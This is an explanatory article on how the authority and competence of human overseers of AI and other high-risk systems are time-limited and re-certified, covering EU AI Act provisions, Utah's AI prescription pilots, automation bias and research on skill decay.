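# Time-limited authority and re-certification of people who oversee AI and other high-risk systems

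## What gives a person standing to oversee a high-risk system

Time-limited authority is power over a hazardous system or decision that a person holds only for a set period or while certain conditions last. Re-certification is a repeat check that the person still meets those conditions. Air traffic controllers, reactor operators, airline pilots and doctors have long worked under such arrangements. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems have come under them more recently.

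An overseer's job is to monitor a high-risk system or decision process and to intervene when needed. This requires standing, which can be formal or effective. Formal standing means that a law, licence or appointment currently entitles the person to act as an overseer. Effective standing means that the person can in practice notice a problem and intervene, and that others obey. A controller with a valid licence who is too tired to follow the traffic has formal standing but not effective standing.

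### What an overseer does

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the job, so a bystander who happens to spot an error is not an overseer. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening can range from correcting one output to redesigning the system. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A hospital could appoint and train an overseer and buy her a dashboard, but its oversight would still be ineffective if as many patients were harmed, and as badly, as before.

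Gaube and colleagues take their main example from radiology. An AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding), highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. A radiologist compares the output with the images and sees that the tool has missed a bleed. She judges the miss a danger to the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. Gaube and colleagues treat these steps (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene) as a loop, because each intervention changes what there is to monitor next.

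Besides this real-time oversight, the framework has a systemic layer and a compliance layer. In the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer might watch months of results for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. In the compliance layer, someone enforces regulations and contracts. One person can work in several layers, but skill in one is weak evidence of skill in another. A radiologist who reads scans superbly may not know how to interpret drift statistics. A claim that someone is "qualified to oversee the AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

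### Four conditions of standing

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change what the system does or what follows from it), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and her options), self-control (she can choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). They add that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that how much is enough depends on the setting.

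This account describes a person at one moment and leaves open where her abilities come from. Regulators and employers have to work with things that someone can grant, record and withdraw. The four most important are competence, authority, fitness for duty and organisational support. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Act requires competence, training and authority. These four only partly match the account's conditions. Competence supplies most of epistemic access and fitness supplies much of self-control. Causal power requires both authority and an organisation that respects it, and there is no certificate for fitting intentions.

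European air traffic control has a mature system for checking competence, the knowledge and skill that the task takes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the licensing rules in *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence* and the provisions after it. The organisation that runs the control room writes a "unit competence scheme", which the aviation authority approves. Assessors then judge each controller's practical skill in live traffic. A controller who passes can hold a unit endorsement, a licence entry for a specific sector or working position that lasts at most three years. To extend it, the controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, taken refresher training and passed an assessment in the last three months before the end date. The scheme must also limit continuous absence from the position to 90 days or less. Rules that require the holder to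 have done a minimum amount of work within a recent period are called recency requirements. A controller who lets the endorsement expire must repeat the whole endorsement course.

Authority is the right to act and to have one's decision count. The unit endorsement also confers this right, but only for the positions it covers, so even a highly skilled controller may not direct traffic in a neighbouring sector without an endorsement for it. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, the controller's authority includes ignoring an AI recommendation and disabling a system that malfunctions. In medicine, a licensing board usually grants the right to practise, while the hospital grants the right to overrule a particular tool. A letter of appointment and a set of computer permissions serve as evidence of the second right and together set the overseer's mandate, which is the scope and duration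 of her power. Authority ends when the board withdraws the licence, when the mandate expires, or when the overseer moves to a job that the mandate does not cover.

Fitness for duty is harder to certify because it can be lost overnight. Under EASA's *Regulation (EU) 2015/340*, controllers in live traffic need a valid medical certificate, but a certificate can't show whether its holder is rested on a given day. The rules therefore add a status called provisional inability. Controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop and notify their employer at once, and the employer can also declare the inability itself. The grounds include drugs, injury, fatigue, sickness and stress, as well as unmet competence requirements. For the health-related grounds, EASA's guidance expects the status to last no more than seven days, pending a medical review. The design is sensible, but it has an obvious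 weakness in that it relies on exhausted people to notice that they are exhausted, or on employers to remove them from duty even when that leaves too few staff. It also does little about boredom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's attention would wander.

For an intervention to work, the employer must supply time, information, colleagues to call on, and protection for people who stop the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions that asks for organisational practices, training and technical safeguards to support oversight (EDPS, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper, summarising the checklist, mentions escalation procedures, logs, performance indicators and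 root-cause analysis after failures. These measures all leave written records, but operators' freedom to act "without fear of repercussions", which is recommended in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a summary of earlier EDPS advice, does not. The best evidence of whether operators have that freedom is probably what happened to the last person who overrode the system.

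Overseers can also lose support without anyone withdrawing it. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who has to file a report after every override and so lets doubtful outputs stand. A workshop study in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effects of too little time. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They said they needed, among other things, a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities.

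### Valid on paper, able in practice

Formal standing depends on records of competence, authority and fitness, while effective standing depends on the actual state of all four conditions. A person can have either one without the other, as the example of four hypothetical radiologists at one hospital shows.

| | Effective standing | No effective standing |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal standing** | *Valid and able.* She has a current licence and appointment, and reads each scan before she looks at the AI score. When she corrects a report, the ward acts on her version. | *Valid but unable.* He has the same papers and 15 seconds per scan. He has accepted every score for a month. |
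| **No formal standing** | *Able but expired.* Her licence ran out on Friday because she forgot to renew it. On Monday she catches a missed bleed, and the ward, unaware, follows her report. | *Neither.* His licence ended three years ago, but his login still works. He covers a night shift with a version of the tool that he has never seen. |

Anyone searching the licence register would find both people in the bottom row within minutes, but couldn't tell the two in the top row apart because their files are identical. The second radiologist's problem is how he spends his shift, and the files record only events, such as a course, a signature or a date.

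More elaborate paperwork does not help much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) sketches a checklist that an auditor might use: the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. Every item could be true of an overseer who has only 15 seconds per scan. The stop button might even be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to make a difference, because it is broken or because everyone downstream ignores it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns more generally that a human's mere presence in the process will probably not stop a system from harming or wronging people.

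The alternative is to test people at work. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Such tests are expensive, need specialists, and may not carry over from one setting to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after each system update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using empirical tests only where a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it would miss overseers who satisfy the checklist and still cannot do the job, because their checklist results are clear.

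One well-studied route into that cell is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. With the haemorrhage tool, a radiologist who endorses a false alarm makes a commission error, and one who misses a bleed that the tool did not flag makes an omission error. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational to attend to other things. When nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness.

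Wrong advice from an AI can greatly reduce the accuracy of the people checking it, even experienced ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, moderately experienced readers' from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI product was a sham and erred often, so the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital with a real tool. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulation that points in the same direction. Among 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect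 advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below its level without AI.

The mammogram figures also suggest that an overseer's examination should include cases the tool gets wrong. The three groups all scored around 80% when the suggestions were right, and clearly differed only when they were wrong. An examiner who used only cases the tool gets right could not have told the groups apart, and would have learned nothing about how well they recognize the tool's errors, which is the skill an overseer most needs.

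### How formal standing ends

A lapse is a person's loss of formal or effective standing, whether or not anyone notices. Licensing bodies use the word more narrowly and define it differently from one another, so anyone who compares records across regimes has to check what each body means by its terms. Under Oregon's *License Statuses*, which cover doctors, a licence is "lapsed" when the holder has failed to renew it and "expired" only after it has been lapsed for four years or more. In Arizona's *License Legend*, a licence is "expired" when its date has passed without renewal, and "lapsed" describes an unrenewed licence during a grace period.

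Dr Mira Holt, an invented radiologist, holds a medical licence and a two-year appointment to oversee the haemorrhage tool, with power to switch it off. A licence, certificate or appointment expires when it ends on a set date or at a set event. If Holt's licence expires on 30 June and she has not renewed it, she loses the right to practise, even though nobody has judged her work and her skill at reading scans has not changed.

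Suppose a licence holder renews on time and then spends 18 months running her department's budget. Her licence has not expired, but under a recency requirement it could become inactive, and she could not use it until she regained recent practice. Oregon applies a similar rule to doctors who work there only intermittently, under a "locum tenens" licence. If they do not practise in the state during the two-year licence period, the licence returns to inactive status at renewal.

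An authority has to decide to suspend or revoke a licence, so somebody first has to notice a problem. Say a colleague complains that Holt has been signing reports without opening the images. The medical board may suspend her licence, temporarily removing her right to practise, while it investigates. Oregon allows such suspensions to be indefinite. If the board finds that the complaint is true, it may revoke the licence, which means withdrawing it for cause. A doctor in Oregon can apply for restoration two years after a revocation, but the board may refuse.

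Holt's mandate can also end while she remains a licensed radiologist with a clean record. In December her two-year appointment finishes and the hospital gives the role to someone else. She may go on reading scans, but she no longer has the right to switch off the tool. The public register never listed her appointment, so it will not show the change. The hospital's own files will, but if nobody in the IT department reads them, her account will still be able to switch off the tool.

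## What AI laws say about how long an overseer stays qualified

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets no date on which an overseer's qualification expires, although the certificates that independent bodies issue for AI systems do expire. If Holt's hospital is in the European Union, the Act will cover its use of the haemorrhage tool. The Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement or border control, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The haemorrhage tool would probably fall into the second group, since those laws include the rules on medical devices. The Act splits the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which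 uses it under its own authority, as the hospital does.

### A continuing duty without a renewal date

Article 14 is mostly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and spot anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could satisfy all this with a clear manual, a display of error rates and a working stop button, and leave the hospital to determine whether Holt in particular can use them.

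Article 14 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces from a street camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Because the rule applies to each match, a verifier who was competent when she took the job but has since lost the skill would not satisfy it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are likely to be the main users of these systems, so the exception could cover more uses than the rule does.

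The general rule on overseers, Article 26(2), requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). These requirements come close to the four conditions of standing but omit fitness for duty. The article does not define competence, training, authority or support, and it does not expressly protect an overseer from dismissal.

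One could read Article 26(2) as requiring a check only on the day of assignment. "Assign" describes a single act, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The lawmakers also set no interval for rechecking overseers, although they set other time limits in the same article. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and those who run biometric identification on recorded material to find a criminal suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours and report on such use every year.

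The better reading is that the duty lasts as long as the oversight does. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, which depends on the system in use and can change with a new version. Under Article 14, effective oversight covers the whole period of use. Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, which they can hardly do through someone who cannot recognise one. The lawmakers set no interval, but this shows only that they left the timing to the deployer. No court can settle the point until Article 26 starts to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

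Suppose the hospital appoints Holt in 2029 and never checks her again. If Article 26(2) requires only an initial check, the hospital remains in compliance. If the duty continues, the hospital is in breach from the day Holt can no longer judge the tool's output, but there will be no record of when that was. An inspector of air traffic controllers can look for an expired endorsement, but an inspector under the AI Act would have to prove that a particular person lacked a particular skill at a particular time, which is much harder. Most breaches would probably go unnoticed until a patient came to harm.

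A provider's instructions for use could still set a renewal date, because deployers must follow them. Article 26(3) also refers to the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. If the maker of the haemorrhage tool wrote in its instructions that overseers must pass a test on 50 scans every year, the hospital would probably have to hold the test. The maker could then blame a hospital that skipped the test, but it might also lose sales, since hospitals may prefer a rival tool that requires no annual test.

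### Certificates for AI systems

Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU countries designate to assess products. When one certifies a high-risk AI system, the certificate lasts at most five years for systems under Annex I and four years for those under Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, but each one depends on a re-assessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

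Nothing equivalent applies to overseers. In 2034 the hospital could be using a tool that an outside body has re-examined within the past five years, supervised by a radiologist whom nobody has examined since 2029. This is probably because the Act grew out of EU product law, under which outside bodies inspect products and customers are responsible for their own staff. The contrast is less sharp for most Annex III systems, whose providers may assess their own products and so will never hold a certificate that could expire.

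### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 44, but it delayed the start of Articles 14 and 26. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The stated reason was that technical standards and national assessment bodies were running late. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own confirmation that the standards were ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the Parliament both rejected this in favour of fixed dates.

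The postponement does not cover Article 44, which started to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* page. The EU's rules on when a system's certificate expires have therefore been in force for some months, but its rule on the competence of the system's overseers will not apply for another year.

The overseer rule may never apply to many older systems. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private hospital that starts using the haemorrhage tool in 2027, and never receives a significantly redesigned version, might therefore never have a duty under Article 26(2) to assign the tool a competent overseer. Medical law and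 the hospital's ordinary duty of care would still apply.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 may be relaxed for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission could therefore ease Article 14's design duty for medical devices, but it could not use this power to excuse hospitals from assigning competent people, because that duty is in Article 26. The Commission must now also issue guidelines on Article 26. These would be an obvious place to recommend a renewal interval, though they would not bind courts.

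The amendment that directly concerns people's knowledge is to Article 4, on AI literacy. The article has applied since February 2025 and, until December 2027, is the Act's only rule on how much a deployer's staff must know. The 2024 wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. A November 2025 proposal would have replaced this mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final text keeps a weaker duty. Organisations must "take measures to support the development" of literacy but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the recitals, which also describe literacy as a matter of lifelong learning, the stricter version burdened smaller companies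 in particular.

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) says on its *AI literacy* page that organisations need neither a certificate nor a standard course. It advises them to keep records and offer refresher training when systems or their context change. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results.

The less strict literacy rule in Article 4 does not relax Article 26(2). An online course on the basics of AI for all radiologists might satisfy Article 4, but it would not show that Holt is competent to oversee the haemorrhage tool. From August 2028, the hospital will need someone with that competence.

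### Guidance, federal rules and standards

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives more practical advice in its non-binding guide to human oversight. It recommends training everyone who interacts with a high-risk system and evaluating whether they have absorbed the training. One of the guide's two running examples is a smart insulin pump, for which a doctor must validate each dose the AI proposes. In that example, the guide calls for continuous evaluation and special attention to new releases, such as one that covers new diseases or changes the timing of doses. It sets no interval in months or years.

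AESIA's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system is made to produce some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose on the basis of abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to flag it and enter the right one. The mammogram experiment suggested that only cases where the system is wrong separate good overseers from poor ones. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could injure a patient. The restriction is sensible, but people who know they are being tested are probably more alert than they would be at the end of an ordinary shift.

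In the US, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires federal agencies to train the people who work with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output has serious effects on rights or safety, so that they can interpret and act on that output. Each agency decides how often to provide the training. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard for a particular use, but the agency must then track the waiver and review it periodically. As in the EU, the rules set a review cycle for the system's paperwork but not for the overseer's qualification.

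Two international standards deal with competence, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to decide what competence its people need, make sure they have it and keep evidence. Certification covers the organisation, not any individual. ISO/IEC 17024, which applies to bodies that certify people in any field, does require recertification. The certifier must set and justify the period, taking into account factors such as changes in technology and the risks an incompetent person would pose, but the standard does not prescribe a number of years.

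SAIG, a private certifier, sells personal AI certificates that are valid for 24 months. According to its *Recertification* page, holders renew by collecting continuing-education points and passing a short check on what has changed. Expired certificates stay in its register, marked as expired. SAIG chose the 24-month period itself, and sellers earn money from renewals. The AI Act does not require any such certificate, and holding one does not prove compliance with Article 26(2), though a deployer could offer it as evidence.

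### Utah: oversight that shrinks on schedule

Utah instead reduces human review as the AI builds up a record. The state's AI office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product "for a limited, supervised period" (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*), but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that it had state approval for a pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

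Two earlier pilots, in which AI systems renew existing prescriptions, follow the same pattern. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the stages for one company, Legion, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes those for another, Doctronic.

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Long-term review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |
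| Legion (renewals) | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | None as a separate stage | Random sample of about 10% |

In the Nolla pilot, the physician's power to stop a prescription before it reaches the patient expires at the 100th patient. Her skill and licence are unchanged, and nobody re-certifies her. Her mandate shrinks because of what the AI has done. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's permission for the pilot is also temporary, lasting 12 months from the day Nolla makes the AI available unless the parties extend it. Nolla must follow the oversight methods in its proposal, and all parties must sign any change to them.

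A reasonable argument for this design is that physicians' time is scarce, and people who check hundreds of correct outputs in a row tend to stop paying attention. A physician who reviews a tenth of the cases may well read them more carefully than one who has to approve them all. AESIA nevertheless advises against relying on after-the-fact review in high-risk uses, because some harm is hard to reverse. That worry is modest for an acne cream but greater for the drugs that Doctronic's system renews, which treat conditions such as diabetes and hypertension.

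The thresholds are also weaker evidence than they seem. To pass its first stage, Legion's AI may disagree with the physician in at most four of 250 cases. If the physician sees the AI's decision before making her own, automation bias will push agreement up, and a careless reviewer will help the AI qualify for lighter review. It would be safer for physicians to decide before seeing the AI's answer, or to plant errors, as AESIA suggests. The samples are small too, so even if reviewers found no serious error among Nolla's first 500 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170. A good record is evidence about the version of the AI that produced it, so review should return to the first stage after a major update.

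In a letter on 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, which had been running since January, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which reports that 11 of the 14 board members signed the letter. By October the state had gone further and let Nolla's AI write first prescriptions as well as renewals.

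### Fixed dates or flexible duties

The main argument for a fixed renewal date is that outsiders can check it. Under a flexible duty, the hospital decides whether Holt is still competent, and it would have to pay to retrain her or find a replacement if she were not. A fixed date removes that decision from the hospital. It also catches gradual decline. A new release of the tool might prompt someone to test her, but no such event marks the slow loss of a skill.

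However, fixed re-certification dates suit AI poorly. Holt could pass her test on Monday and receive a substantially different tool on Friday, two years before her next test. This is why AESIA and the Bundesnetzagentur tie refresher training to changes in the system. Deployers also range from a small clinic with one tool to a border agency with dozens, and the Bundesnetzagentur argues that no standard training could suit them all. Renewal on a fixed date can also become a formality if a ten-minute quiz is enough to renew a certificate.

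Cost is a weaker objection for Article 26(2) than it was for Article 4, because Article 26(2) covers only the people who oversee high-risk systems, a much smaller group. The literacy duty in Article 4, which the EU softened because of the burden it imposed, covers everyone who works with any AI system on an organisation's behalf.

A law could combine the two approaches, as European air traffic control does with its three-year cap and locally written competence schemes. A similar rule for AI might require overseers to take a test with planted errors at least every two years and after every major release, and let the deployer choose the cases. Defining a major release would be the difficult part, since providers would have an incentive to call every update minor.

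Some financial regulators put overall accountability ahead of checks on individual AI outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, consider human oversight of single outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They think firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before the technology arrived. Members of an AI consortium that the Bank convenes noted that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt AI agents and use them in dealings with the market (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). It is still unclear what accountability would involve in practice, and a committee of UK members of parliament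 has asked the Financial Conduct Authority for guidance on it by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

A bank that took this view might worry less about when each checker last passed a test and more about whether the executive in charge of AI lending still understands the process. This approach suits a system that drafts thousands of customer letters a day better than one that reads head scans, where a process that works well on average can still miss one patient's bleed. The executive would also depend on staff who can recognise an error, and would need a way to check whether they still can.

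## How competence is lost through disuse and through changes to the system

An overseer who could reliably spot a system's errors in January may be unable to do so in December. She may have forgotten part of her training, usually because her job rarely called for it. Or she may remember all of it, but the system has changed and her training no longer fits. Suppose Holt learned that the haemorrhage tool tends to miss thin bleeds just under the skull, so she always looks there first. If a new version catches those bleeds but misses small ones near the brainstem, she will start in the wrong part of the scan. A refresher course on the old material would help someone who had forgotten it, but it would strengthen a habit that Holt needs to drop.

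### How fast unused skills fade

To measure forgetting, psychologists train people, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. They report the loss as an effect size, d, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If d is −1, the average person after the break scores about as well as someone who was at the 16th percentile just after training.

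Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, analysed 178 such results, with a combined sample of 8,719, after dropping 11 outliers. The average d was −0.95. It was −1.01 after breaks of one to seven days, −0.65 after one to three months, −1.03 after six months to a year, and −1.27 after more than a year, though only three results involved breaks that long. Losses tended to grow with time, but unevenly, probably because the studies in each group tested different tasks.

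The abstract gives a d of −1.4 for those longest breaks, which means that the average person scored lower than about 92% of people who had just finished training. That is a very large loss, but the discussion makes it sound small by describing it as performance at "less than 92%" of the earlier level.

People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and accuracy fell about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Both results are discouraging for AI oversight, because recognising that a plausible output is wrong is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters. Test conditions made an even larger difference, with losses averaging −0.94 when the second test matched the original conditions and −2.07 when it did not, although only four results fell into the latter group. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data, so the figures may not carry over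 well to people at work.

A much larger meta-analysis by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats the length of the break as continuous instead of sorting breaks into groups. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after 13 months. On measures that combined the two, they lost half after 11 months.

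Results vary widely around these averages. In the dissertation behind the article, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) calculated that the length of the break explained only about 14% of the differences between results on accuracy. Accuracy lasted better on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks. Complex skills also tended to last better than simple ones, perhaps because people put more effort into learning them. Occasional practice helped too, even if it was only an earlier retention test. Nearly half of the breaks were shorter than a week and only 29 out of 493 were longer than six months, so the estimates for a year or more are based on little data.

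Tatel also counted only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube, and excluded tasks that people complete by speaking or choosing an answer. Much of an AI overseer's work is judgement at a screen, so the largest body of evidence leaves it out. A smaller meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covers knowledge as well as skill. It found a milder average loss of −0.38 across 111 effects, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break. An employer can reasonably expect some loss within months, but the research does not provide a timetable for a rule on AI oversight.

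### From a retention curve to a renewal date

If a regulator did know how fast a skill faded, it could work out how often to test people. Suppose that the share of a skill that an overseer retains after t months without practice is

R(t) = exp(−t/24).

The numbers are invented. The curve starts at 100% on the last day of training and falls by about 4% of its current value each month. Setting R(t) equal to a chosen floor f and taking logarithms gives the number of months until the curve reaches that floor, t = −24 × ln(f). It reaches an 80% floor after 5.4 months and a 90% floor after 2.5 months. Raising the floor from 80% to 90% more than doubles the number of tests, from about two a year to almost five. With one test a year, the overseer would be at 61% when she took it.

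Real curves differ from this one, partly because tasks differ. The invented curve takes 16.6 months to fall by half, whereas people in the 2025 meta-analysis lost half of their gains in accuracy in 6.5 months. A curve of the same shape with that shorter half-life would reach the 80% floor after 2.1 months and the 90% floor after one month. The shape is also uncertain. Tatel chose a straight line because curves fitted the data on speed and mixed performance no better. Curves fitted the accuracy data better, but only by implying that an unused skill improves at some point during the break.

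An overseer who uses a skill every week never loses much of it, which is why US reactor operators, for example, must work a minimum number of shifts. The level she reached in training also matters. If she kept practising until she reached 120% of the pass mark, she would take 9.7 months to fall to 80% of it. Psychologists call this extra practice overlearning. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews that rank it as the most important influence on retention, but their own data showed only a weak effect, based on 30 results that covered a narrow range of extra practice.

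The curve also describes the average overseer. When she reaches the 80% floor, roughly half of her colleagues are already below it, so a regulator who wants nearly everyone above the floor must test before 5.4 months have passed.

People relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, so refresher training can be short. But an overseer may not get a practice attempt before the skill is needed. Tatel gives the example of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which the quality of the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. Similarly, if Holt has not seen a missed bleed for six months, the next one will be in a real patient, with no chance to practice first.

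### Pilots who supervise the autopilot

Overseers are seldom idle like the people in these experiments. They go to work every day and watch a machine do what they used to do themselves. Airline pilots have been in this position for decades.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. All had trained thoroughly in flying without automation, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

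The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. With those aids off, they left the assigned course on only one of 48 occasions while flying towards the airport. Their navigation was much worse. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error.

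The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When an altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but 12 followed the faulty reading away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of the group set it off at least four times. Most of these pilots could still do the first part of an overseer's job, noticing a problem, but they often failed at the next part, working out what was wrong and what to do about it.

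The study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they had lost skill, or how much. Casner and colleagues suspect that passive supervision is the cause, because pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation could also arise because pilots who are inattentive by temperament both daydream more and make more mistakes, regardless of automation. An older experiment that they describe gives firmer evidence that manual and cognitive skills decline differently. After four months without flying, its pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their cognitive skills had clearly deteriorated.

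An authority that counted only total flying time when deciding renewals would judge these pilots well practised, because they had flown hundreds of hours in the past year. But that total includes hours spent watching the automation. The seven pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures. An AI overseer tested on the same ten planted errors every year could likewise pass each time and learn little about recognising a new one.

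### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Only a few studies have measured whether working with AI weakens a professional's unaided performance, and the best-known result comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera. Computer-aided detection software can mark suspected polyps on the video as the camera moves. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

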